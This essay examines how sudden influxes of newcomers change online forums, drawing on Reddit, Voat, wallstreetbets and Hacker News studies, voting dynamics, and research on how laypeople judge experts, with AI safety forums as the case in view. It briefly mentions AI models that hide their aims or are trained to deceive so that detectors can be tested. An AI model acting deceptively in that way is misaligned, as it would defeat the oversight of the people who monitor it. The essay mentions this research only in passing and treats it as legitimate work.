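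The complaint figures have a similar weakness. Suppose only veterans complain and everyone comments equally often. If veterans' share of users fell from 73 per cent to 35, as in the example, each veteran would have to complain about twice as often to keep complaints at the same percentage of all comments. The rate could therefore stay steady even if veterans became much unhappier. Lin and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that the veterans' discontent may have shown up in the temporary dip in votes instead.

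Scores also rose in Reddit communities that had no such influx. Facepalm, a community of similar size that Reddit did not put on the list, had steadily rising scores and no major dip. This makes it more likely that the newcomers caused the dip, but it also means the later rise is weaker evidence that growth improved the discussion. A score is a total, so it can rise just because more people are voting.

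The sample was also favourable, because Reddit's administrators picked communities that were already popular and had broad appeal. Lin and colleagues warn that niche communities may respond differently. The LessWrong post *the subreddit size threshold* argues, based on its author's own reading, that a community's best posts improve as it grows, up to a point, but are clearly getting worse by about 100,000 users. NotTheOnion had more than twice that many subscribers before its surge began. If the threshold exists, the study may have looked at communities already past it.

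Sudden influxes probably harm small forums more than large ones. *Community Resilience* (2022) examined communities that received sudden attention and found that large ones suffered less than small ones, according to *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of the Reddit community r/antiwork. A forum as small as LessWrong was in 2012 has few veterans, so it would probably fare worse than the Reddit results suggest.

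### The horror forum that coped

NoSleep, a horror-fiction group, was one of the ten communities and is the best-documented case of a forum that absorbed an influx. Commenters must treat the stories as true. Even praising the author for a nice story breaks the rule, because it spoils the illusion. Newcomers who didn't know the rule could easily have ruined the forum.

The Community Data Science Collective interviewed 12 people who used the forum, including moderators, writers and people who only read and voted. One said "it's gotten bigger but not necessarily worse". The interviewees gave much of the credit to about a dozen moderators, who enforced the rules strictly and agreed on their decisions in a private group. Ordinary members helped by voting down comments that broke the illusion until Reddit hid them. Software helped too, by flagging likely violations, displaying a reminder in the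 empty comment box and limiting each person to one story every 24 hours.

All of this let each veteran handle more newcomers. A downvote takes a second and an automatic reminder takes no time, so NoSleep could correct far more people than by writing to each one. NoSleep also slowed down the most prolific newcomers, which gave them time to learn.

After the influx, moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable and barred those involving demons or vampires. Some established writers resented this, and one interviewee contributed less as a result. Another interviewee thought the comments had become unnatural, because people were allowed to discuss the story but not to share their own experiences as they would elsewhere on Reddit.

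Twelve interviews can't show that a community of millions was unharmed. Only one interviewee described themselves as a former member, and the people most upset by the change were the least likely to still be there to interview. The researchers were somewhat reassured that no interviewee recalled a mass departure. In *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2017), two of the researchers welcomed the study by Lin and colleagues as a quantitative test of their own work. That study covers many more people, but it isn't fully independent because both studies include NoSleep.

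NoSleep's central rule was also unusually easy to enforce, because any regular can see within seconds whether a comment treats a story as true. On an AI safety forum, a polite and well-written comment may repeat an argument that specialists answered years ago. Only members who know the answer will notice, so fewer people can correct the comment, and each correction takes longer. NoSleep's methods should therefore work better against rudeness and spam than against missing background knowledge.

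### Short bursts

Many surges last hours rather than months. In *Understanding Community Resilience*, Chan, Lambert and colleagues (2024) studied 6,306 posts that reached r/popular, a feed that millions of Reddit users see daily. Compared with other posts in the same communities, these posts attracted on average 70 times as many newcomers, 45 times as many comments and 42 times as many comments that were later removed.

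Removals rose about as much as comments did, so the proportion of bad comments, at least as moderators judged them, seems to have stayed roughly the same. But a volunteer moderator who normally removes one comment from a thread might suddenly have to remove 42. The wider effect on a community's activity lasted about 12 hours, and it was shorter and milder in communities that had stricter moderation or had experienced an influx before.

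People who arrive at the height of a burst also tend to leave soon. *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (Attanasio, Corso and colleagues, 2025) examines r/conspiracy, a Reddit community for conspiracy theories, in 2019. The financier Jeffrey Epstein was arrested on 6 July and died in jail on 10 August, after which the community appeared on Reddit's homepage. People who first posted in the month after his death left sooner than those who first posted between the arrest and the death. The later group also wrote less like established members than people who had joined in the earlier period to discuss Epstein.

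The gaps in language were small, and the study can't show whether the earlier arrivals adapted or had been more alike to begin with. Established members became markedly less abusive in their posts around the day of Epstein's death and stayed that way for the rest of the year, perhaps because they knew outsiders were watching.

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the burst did not fundamentally shift the centre of the community's language, which they calculated only from established members' posts. Their result shows that the newcomers didn't move towards the regulars, but it is weaker evidence of what a visitor reading everyone's posts would have found. It also suggests that a magazine article or a viral video will bring AI safety forums many people who never stay long enough to change the norms.

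### When the newcomers' norms won

Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation, shows what can happen when newcomers remain in the majority for years. People moved there whenever Reddit banned one of its more extreme communities. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) followed six of Voat's ordinary discussion groups, on subjects like games, technology and funny pictures, through four of these bans between 2015 and 2020.

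Newcomers made up 60 to 80 per cent of active users in most periods. They became increasingly likely to reply to one another rather than to established members, and by August 2018 the two groups hardly interacted. Software scored the toxicity of each comment, meaning its abusive or hateful language, from 0 to 1. The average score doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 in mid-2018, then stayed near that level. In most months, fewer than 5 per cent of the newcomers became as well connected as the most prominent tenth of established members.

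This resembles the case of overloaded veterans, in which newcomers learn from one another because there are too few veterans to teach them. By the time the groups mixed again, after 2018, many established members had come in earlier waves, and new arrivals picked up the abusive habits those waves had brought.

Voat is a poor guide to ordinary influxes. Many of its newcomers came from communities that Reddit had banned for harassment, so they already had strong norms, and Voat had hardly any moderators. Zhou and Zhou cite research on mergers between teams in the game *World of Warcraft*, which found that the outcome depended partly on whether the newcomers' existing habits and relationships suited the team they joined. People who discover AI safety through a news story mostly arrive one at a time, without a shared culture to impose.

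Tomašević and colleagues counted anyone who had joined since the latest ban as a newcomer, so a newcomer could have been a member for almost two years. Toxicity kept rising long after the number of active users had peaked at about 11,000 in July 2015 and fallen to between 2,000 and 3,000. The number of users can't explain that continued rise, but the loss of the original members might. Over the same years, the number of established users who were still regularly active fell from about 800 to 200. They describe what happened and do not claim to have shown that the bans caused it.

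Even on Voat, a group's subject affected how toxic it was. Averaged over the whole period, the technology group was only 2 per cent more toxic than its counterpart on Reddit, while the group for funny pictures was 81 per cent more toxic. Tomašević and colleagues suggest that people have fewer occasions for personal conflict when a discussion is focused on its topic.

### A test against the facts

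None of these measures shows whether people were right. Investment forums are one of the few places where this can be checked, because their advice can eventually be compared with market results.

In January 2021, members of r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit community for risky stock trading, helped drive up the share price of the video-game retailer GameStop, and the publicity brought in many new users. *Short, Colorful, and Irreverent!* found that the newcomers differed significantly from the regulars in post length and emoji use. *Place Your Bets?* (2024) found a more important change in the community's research reports on individual companies. The reports' recommendations predicted both share returns and news about companies' cash flow before the GameStop episode, but predicted neither afterwards.

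The decline was concentrated in reports about stocks that were grabbing attention or that traders hoped to push up by buying together, and such reports became much more common after the surge. The community seems to have come to value guessing what the crowd would buy next over working out what a company was worth. The forum's success alone doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Once millions of people read a forum's advice, prices may move too quickly for anyone to profit from it, but that should have weakened all the reports.

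The study does not show that newcomers wrote the worse reports. Veterans may also have changed their habits after watching some people get rich from GameStop. Its conclusion, that the episode altered the community's culture, could be true in either case. Of these cases, this is still the closest parallel to AI safety, because the forum existed to reach correct conclusions on a difficult subject and its accuracy fell after a burst of fame. Investors could discover the decline within months, but many of the claims debated on AI safety forums concern systems that don't exist yet, so a similar decline there could go unnoticed for much longer.

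## How voting favours posts that are easy to judge

Newcomers can change a forum without writing anything. On most forums they can vote, and votes decide which posts other people see.

### How a vote-ranked page works

A new post starts with few or no votes. The first people to see it vote or scroll past. Software ranks the post using its votes and age, and its position on the page affects how many people see it next. Some of them vote too, and the cycle repeats until the post is too old to rank highly.

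Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links, uses a simple version of this. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula, leaving aside penalties for certain kinds of story, as:

score = (upvotes − 1)⁰·⁸ ÷ (age in hours + 2)¹·⁸

LessWrong adopted the same method when it relaunched, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. Logged-in members now see a front page that is half ranked this way and half chosen by recommendation software. Staff also boost posts on rationality, which they began doing when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else.

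A post's initial position strongly affects how many upvotes it receives. Stoddard compared Hacker News stories that entered the ranking within half an hour of submission with exactly three upvotes. Whether such a story started on the first or second page depended on which other stories were competing at that moment. Those that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with five for those that started on the second.

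### Thirty seconds against twenty minutes

In *What I've Learned from Hacker News*, Paul Graham (2009), who created the site, describes a "Fluff Principle": where users' votes rank the links, whatever people can judge most easily will crowd out the rest unless the site takes specific measures against it. In his example, readers have to work to decide whether a new theorem deserves a vote. An amusing cartoon takes less effort, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people upvote it without reading it.

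Suppose two posts appear on a forum at the same time. One takes thirty seconds to read, and the other is technical and takes twenty minutes. One reader a minute opens each post. Nine in ten finish the short post, and half of those upvote it. Only a quarter finish the technical post, but 80 per cent of those upvote it. In the second hour, the short post is near the top of the page and gets twice as many readers as in the first, while the technical post has slipped and gets half as many.

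| | Thirty-second post | Twenty-minute post |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who open it in the first hour | 60 | 60 |
| Readers who finish it within that hour | 54 | 10 |
| Upvotes in the first hour | 27 | 8 |
| Readers who open it in the second hour | 120 | 30 |
| Total upvotes after two hours | 81 | 16 |

People who read the technical post like it much better, but after an hour it has less than a third of the short post's votes. Under the Hacker News formula, even if the short post then got no more votes, its score would take more than two hours to fall to the technical post's current level.

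The technical post's votes also arrive late, since anyone who opens it in the last twenty minutes of the hour is still reading when the hour ends. This delay matters on a fast-moving site, but on LessWrong, where a post can stay in view for days, the post loses more votes because three-quarters of readers give up.

*Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study that tracked Reddit users' activity, found that they had voted on 73 per cent of 41,540 posts without first opening the content or the comments. Frequent voters were no more likely to do this than infrequent ones. A voter who sees only the title can easily agree with a slogan, but has little basis for judging a technical result.

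Hacker News did not fill up with fluff, at least in its first two years. Weekday visitors rose from about 1,600 to 22,000, and Graham thought the front page still had roughly the stories it would have had at the start, though the typical comment may have got a little worse. But the site was already banning the most common kinds of fluff, and its editors were removing empty rants and rewriting titles that sounded like rallying cries, so we can't tell from its front page what voting alone would have done.

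### What an influx adds

When many people join at once, each post competes with more posts for attention. Submissions to LessWrong grew faster than its readership in 2025, and the number per visitor rose by at least 50%, including submissions that moderators rejected. Lin and colleagues found that growth on Reddit concentrated attention on a smaller share of posts.

People who face too many choices tend to look for shortcuts. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) analysed 250 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange. Its results suggest that people choosing the best answer relied on rules of thumb instead of evaluating every answer.

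An influx also changes who votes. Suppose a forum has 100 regular voters, including 20 specialists who can tell whether a technical argument works. Of the specialists, 80 per cent upvote a sound post and 10 per cent upvote a flawed one. The other 80 voters judge posts by tone. The flawed post has a slightly more appealing tone, so 35 per cent of them upvote it, compared with 30 per cent for the sound one. The sound post wins by 40 votes to 30. If 300 newcomers join and also judge by tone, the flawed post wins by 135 to 130, although the specialists vote as before.

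Reversing the result takes more than 200 extra voters, and an influx of readers may bring far fewer. About half of the people studied in *Consumers and Curators* voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions with Reddit. Graham guessed that only the more thoughtful users bother to submit and upvote links, in which case an extra random user does almost no harm.

Voters also use the author's name as a shortcut. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) describes an 89-week experiment on a social news site that randomly showed or hid commenters' names on nearly 350,000 comments. Some people's comments attract more votes because of how much they write, their reputation, or their habit of returning votes. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media, Taylor et al. (2023)* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024) reports that visible names accounted for between 28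 and 61 per cent of the variation in voting linked to these three factors. Voters who rely on reputation are no longer judging the comment, though a good reputation can be a sensible reason to trust someone.

### What one early vote can do

Voters also copy one another. This is hard to show by watching a forum, because a comment with many votes may simply be good. To avoid this problem, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, randomly assigned votes to comments on a social news site similar to Reddit. Over five months and 101,281 comments, they gave some comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone.

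A false upvote on a comment made the next person to see it 32 per cent more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. These comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other people upvoted the comments to correct what looked like an unfair score, and the two reactions cancelled out.

The false upvotes worked at least partly by changing people's opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that the false upvotes attracted more generous voters. The same kinds of people voted, but they gave a different proportion of upvotes.

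False upvotes attracted more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or information technology. Nobody knows why, though the economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the subjectivity or emotional content of an issue might explain it. On AI safety forums, posts about the inner workings of neural networks resemble information technology stories, while posts about whether to halt AI development resemble political ones. If the pattern holds there, early votes should distort the political discussions more.

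An earlier experiment examined the combined effect of copying and ranking. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest into eight separate "worlds", where each person also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment in effect ran the same process eight times.

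In every world where people could see the download counts, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of downloads, as a forum ranks posts by votes. The best songs, judged by how they did among the independent listeners, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

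Judging a song is a matter of taste, whereas readers can check an argument. But readers who lack the background to check it are in much the same position as the teenagers, with little to go on besides the number on the screen.

### Good posts that nobody noticed

In 2013 Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech measured how often Reddit's voters missed something they would have liked. His students had complained that links they posted were ignored, then succeeded when someone else posted them later. Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013) reports that 52 per cent of the most popular links had already been posted at least once and failed.

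Gilbert suggested that the later poster might have chosen a better time or title, although most of the new titles reused most of the original words. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, replied that readers lose little if a link succeeds only on the third attempt, and that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem".

Gilbert studied only r/pics, a community for pictures. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, found that voters across Reddit as a whole ignored over half of all posts. Many of those posts were presumably bad, so this figure overstates how much good material voters missed. Gilbert's figure has the opposite limitation, because it includes only links that eventually succeeded and leaves out any good ones that never did.

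A lot of what Reddit's voters overlook becomes popular when someone posts it again. Stoddard found that, of the YouTube videos with more than a million views that became popular on Reddit's r/videos community in 2012, 41 per cent had failed there at least once before. Thousands of people might think of sharing a video like that, but hardly anyone except the author would think of resubmitting a technical post about alignment. LessWrong's staff give such posts another chance by making the site's recommendation software draw half of its choices from posts more than a year old.

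### Evidence that votes work

Stoddard's main finding is more favourable to voting. Stoddard recorded the position and votes of stories on Hacker News and five Reddit communities every ten minutes for two weeks in 2014. Stoddard then used these records to estimate how many votes each story would have received if equal numbers of people had seen every story and nobody had seen the scores. The method worked well on data from the music experiment, where the true answer was known.

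The estimates matched the actual scores fairly closely. On a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the Reddit communities. Mediocre stories rarely reached the top, and good ones rarely ended near the bottom. Early luck and position evidently distort scores less on real sites than the experiments might suggest.

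The result covers only stories that got noticed. About 5,000 stories appeared on Hacker News in those two weeks, but only 1,500 entered the main ranking. The rest left too little data to analyse, and Stoddard thinks they probably included a number of good stories.

Stoddard's definition of quality also ranks a cartoon that everyone who sees it upvotes above a theorem that few people can follow, so the study doesn't test the Fluff Principle. Its finding that scores reflect what voters like when they notice it is reassuring about herding, but it can't show whether voters like the right things, which is the more serious worry on a forum trying to reach correct conclusions.

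### Votes on AI safety forums

When LessWrong's staff tested their recommendation software, people clicked on its suggestions 20 to 30 per cent more often than on the ordinary list, but only because it had learned to show them the most sensational titles, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...". Votes did not help correct this, because members seldom voted and, when they did, favoured the clickbait at least as much as other posts.

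On the EA Forum, the ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the EA community itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. Every member has an opinion about the community, but only some can assess a post on AI or animal welfare. Since most people who vote on a post upvote it, the post with the most voters usually scores highest. Some members saw no harm in this, because general readers can take a high score as a sign that they will probably be able to follow the post. On that view, readers can infer very little about quality from a low score, since it may only mean that few people could judge the post.

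Authors complain that their quick posts do better than their careful ones. eukaryote heard this from writers at Lightcone's November residency and, in *Writing advice why people like your quick bullshit takes* (2025), says it happens because quick posts tend to be short, controversial and easy to follow without background. One LessWrong author spent about a month full-time on two posts that scored 71 and 36, while three that took a few hours each scored 57, 60 and 121.

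Some posts that take a lot of work do score well. A commenter on eukaryote's post listed three laborious pieces, all written with LessWrong's readers in mind, that had scored 336, 295 and 241, as well as a careful one on a narrow technical point about evolution that got 57. Another commenter said that the posts they had researched most were nearly always their most popular. More effort also doesn't always make a post better, since an author can spend weeks adding detail that nobody needs.

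A score also counts readers regardless of who they are. In 2017 eukaryote summarised an 83-page report on biosecurity. Very few people cared, but a major funder in the field later thanked eukaryote for saving them the trouble of reading the original.

Voters also sometimes let weak work through. A LessWrong moderator has seen plainly machine-written posts reach about 20 karma. That is below the site's usual average, so voters were unenthusiastic but did not reject the posts. In an earlier thread that the moderator had started, a member offered a machine-written comment as a decent example, but when others objected, the member agreed that it said little.

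Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, gives the clearest evidence that voters miss bad arguments. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah reports seeing a fairly highly upvoted post with plainly faulty reasoning perhaps once or twice a month, and lists examples from both the EA Forum and LessWrong. The posters probably already knew enough to avoid these errors. This is one expert's judgement, but changes in karma support it. After Shah explained the mistake in a comment, the post's karma sometimes began to fall, which suggests that voters had missed the problem and changed their minds once someone pointed it out. Another member suspected that some voters had half-noticed the problem but upvoted anyway because they liked the conclusion. Shah leaves many such posts uncorrected because explaining each mistake takes a fair amount of work.

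## Why experts are hard to tell from confident non-experts

A correction like Shah's can persuade readers who follow the explanation or who know that Shah researches AI safety at DeepMind. After an influx, many readers can't follow the explanation and don't know who Shah is, so they see two strangers disagreeing.

### Goldman's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably believe one self-declared expert over another. For Goldman, an expert holds a large body of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people do, and has the skill to answer new questions with them. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without having either. The layperson has no reliable opinions on the subject and so can't grade the rivals' answers. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman thought laypeople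 could sometimes do better, using five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each side makes for its own view and against its rival's
2. how many other experts agree with each side
3. other experts' appraisals of the rivals, including degrees and professional qualifications
4. each rival's interests and biases
5. each rival's record of being right

Suppose two anonymous commenters on a post about AI risk disagree over whether researchers could detect a model that was hiding its aims. One is a specialist, and the other has read a few articles. A reader new to the subject wants to know which one to believe.

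Readers can check some arguments themselves, for example by opening a paper to see whether an experiment used only small models, but they can't tell whether the method would fail on larger ones. Goldman calls claims that only specialists can assess "esoteric", and expects them to make up a large part of any expert's case. Readers can still watch how the argument goes, because a side that answers every objection probably knows more than a side that answers none. That works better in a staged debate, where both sides have to stay until the end. In a comment thread, the specialist may leave early, and the commenter with more free time appears to win. Goldman also distrusts quick, smooth answers as a sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters can produce them, and language models now can too.

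Agreement is easier to find, because the thread is full of votes and replies. But a head count can mislead, as Goldman shows with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose a specialist endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. A reader who starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false should put its chance at 67 per cent once the specialist endorses it. If an equally good specialist looks into it separately and agrees, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the second person only repeats what the first one said, the chance stays at 67 per cent, and a thousand more followers would not move it. In general, when X has endorsed a claim, Y's endorsement adds evidence only if

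P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim true) > P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim false)

Other people's agreement is evidence for a claim only if they would be less likely to agree if the claim were wrong. Many people in an AI safety thread have learned the subject from the same few authors, and the experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor showed that some upvotes follow earlier upvotes. The reader can't tell how many of the people who agree judged the claim independently.

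Credentials are of little use in an anonymous thread, because anyone can claim to work at an AI laboratory. Karma and scores from software that tries to rank expertise give some indication, but karma comes from voters who may know no more than the reader. A supportive reply from an expert would help if the reader recognised the expert. Membership of the Alignment Forum is better evidence, because the forum approves each member.

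Anonymity also hides who pays the account's owner. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 5 per cent of studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits. Employees of an AI laboratory have a financial reason to call its models safe, as employees of a safety charity do to call them dangerous. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot, because the other experts a layperson might consult share it too. Goldman's example is a research community that exaggerates its evidence to attract funding.

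Goldman thinks a record of being right may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will reach their town, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. On a forum, a reader has to search old comments for predictions that events have since confirmed or refuted, and a new account has no old comments. Anonymity is a smaller obstacle, because someone who uses the same pseudonym for years can still build a record. Goldman adds that people with proven records can vouch for others, such as those they have trained. So if even a few members had records that were easy to check, newcomers would find the forum much easier to judge.

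### What an influx does to a confident voice

A reader who can't use any of this evidence may instead judge commenters by how confident they sound. How well that works depends on the proportion of experts in the forum. Suppose 80 per cent of experts and 30 per cent of everyone else sound confident, and everyone comments equally often.

| | 10 experts, 10 others | 10 experts, 40 others | 10 experts, 90 others |
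|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who sound confident | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Others who sound confident | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Chance that a confident voice is an expert | 73% | 40% | 23% |
| Chance that a hesitant voice is an expert | 22% | 7% | 3% |

Experts in the larger forum are still 2.7 times as likely as non-experts to sound confident, and nobody has become more boastful, so confidence is as informative as before. But only 10 per cent of commenters are now experts, and a confident tone raises the chance that a commenter is one to just 23 per cent. A reader who learned to trust confident voices when the forum was small, and still does, will now be trusting a non-expert more than three times out of four.

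Readers of the larger forum need a much stronger signal to make up for the change in numbers. For a confident commenter there to be an expert 73 per cent of the time, only three of the 90 non-experts could sound confident, instead of 27. Even if a commenter showed three unrelated signs of expertise, each as informative as confidence, the chance that they were an expert would be 68 per cent, still below the 73 per cent that confidence alone gave in the small forum.

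These figures are invented and assume that the influx brings no experts. If 10 of the 80 newcomers were experts, about 40 per cent of confident speakers would be experts.

### Why people trust confidence

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it by showing college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser's probabilities matched the results reasonably well, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought that adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct forecasts. According to an early account from Wake Forest University, where Stone taught, two-thirds of the students said they would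 rather hire the overconfident adviser.

Confidence can also raise a person's status in a group. In 2012 Cameron Anderson, Brion and colleagues proposed that overconfidence is common, despite the harm it does, because it helps people gain status. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) repeated one of their studies and again found that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident. This result supports the proposed motive, but the replication didn't retest whether overconfidence wins status. If the theory is right, an influx should make overconfidence more common, since newcomers arrive without status and some will want it.

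People might abandon these preferences once they see the facts. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people, most of them students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs, and rewarded accuracy with lottery tickets. After each guess, participants saw a fictional adviser's answer and could revise their own. Some advisers sounded very sure of their answers and others did not. Regardless of how sure they sounded, some advisers were right about all five photographs and others were wrong about all five.

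The researchers told some participants after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been. They told others nothing, and offered a third group the information in exchange for one lottery ticket per photograph. They measured how far people moved from their own first guess towards the adviser's answer.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards an unconfident adviser |
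|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Unavailable | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

With free information, the gap between the two advisers was small enough to be due to chance, and people followed whichever adviser was accurate. Without free information, they followed the confident adviser almost completely, whether that adviser was right about every photograph or wrong about all of them.

The group that could buy the information most resembles forum readers, who can check a technical claim if they are willing to spend an hour on it. Most didn't buy it, though it cost only one lottery ticket. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53 per cent checked at least once, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident one. Confidence persuaded people and also discouraged them from finding out whether it was justified. Among people who did pay, the adviser's confidence had no effect on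 how much they changed their minds. But these people chose to pay, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

### When overconfidence backfires

People do punish overconfidence once they can see it. When Sah and colleagues gave participants free information, being wrong hurt a confident adviser's credibility more than an unconfident one's. Participants whose adviser had been wrong every time rated a confident adviser's credibility at 2.4 out of 5 and an unconfident one's at 3.0.

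Whether people are punished for overconfidence depends on how they express it. In a study by Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018), *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, participants assessed cautious and overconfident people as possible advisers and collaborators, then learned how well each had performed. Overconfidence helped at first in every case. Once participants knew the results, they thought less of people who had put their overconfidence into words than of cautious people. They still preferred people who had shown it without words, except where the confidence was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people get away with a confident manner because they can deny having claimed anything.

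Forum posts stay on the page, which should help readers punish overconfidence, provided that people make claims that could turn out to be false and somebody remembers the claim when the result arrives. However, a writer can sound authoritative without making such claims. "Anyone who has thought seriously about this knows that current methods won't scale" sounds confident, but no experiment would prove it wrong, whereas "This method will fail on models released next year" could be tested on those models.

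Some readers may be less impressed by confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation was fairly certain. LessWrong's regulars like people to say how unsure they are, so they may well share this preference. But it wouldn't reliably help them identify experts, because newcomers can pick up a careful tone within days. If 80 per cent of experts and 30 per cent of others hedge their claims, a hedged comment in the larger forum also has a 23 per cent chance of coming from an expert.

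### Slow feedback in a young field

Experts need feedback to learn how confident to be. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but people seldom get such practice. Experience without that feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Police officers, for example, grow more confident in their ability to spot lies over their careers.

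AI safety researchers get quick feedback on some of their work. They can train a small model to deceive, run a detector on it and see the same day whether the detector worked. But most arguments about catastrophe concern systems far more capable than any that exist, and researchers can't run the same test on those. They may therefore have good reason to be confident about their experiments but much less about what the experiments imply.

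The extreme case is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it and there are no past cases to check it against. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the range of experts' guesses from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says 0 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, say about 50 per cent. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are close to 100 per cent.

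A layperson can check an eclipse prediction by waiting for the result, but can't check these guesses that way. Even if the result were known, it would be little help in judging a guess of 50 per cent, which is compatible with either outcome. AI safety also has few of the degrees and professional bodies that show who is qualified in older fields, so its members mostly rely on credentials from other subjects.

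### Who counts as an AI safety expert?

A reporter looking for an AI safety expert might call a professor of machine learning, an alignment researcher, or a forecaster with a good record, and these people often know different things.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and only about ten were safety researchers. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and a third for the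 alignment problem itself. The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar than the rest with standard machine-learning methods, especially the harder ones. So when a professor and an alignment researcher meet in a comment thread, each may correctly think that the other has missed something basic.

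The groups also differed on the risk. Safety researchers clearly disagreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement, while academics averaged 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among those who knew little about scalable oversight, 41 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it well or fairly well.

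This evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about alignment, which may explain some of the correlation. Field gave each participant a short passage to read, most of them warnings about AI or other technologies, and opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one would expect some effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

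Knowing a field's terms doesn't make someone right. A person could explain instrumental convergence perfectly and still be wrong about whether future systems will show it. Goldman counts someone who knows all the evidence and arguments in a field, but draws mostly false conclusions from them, as an expert only in a weak sense. Field's questions can at most identify experts of that kind.

Surveying machine-learning researchers doesn't settle who is right, because the results depend on the question asked. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them about their worries, the answers were very different from the headlines about doom. But when the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human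 power, half of those who replied said 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because so many questions assumed the outlook of an "AI-doomer". If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

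### What forecasting records can show

Of the people who might count as experts, forecasters have the most checkable records, though mostly on subjects other than AI. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, but it is less certain that this skill carries over to AI.

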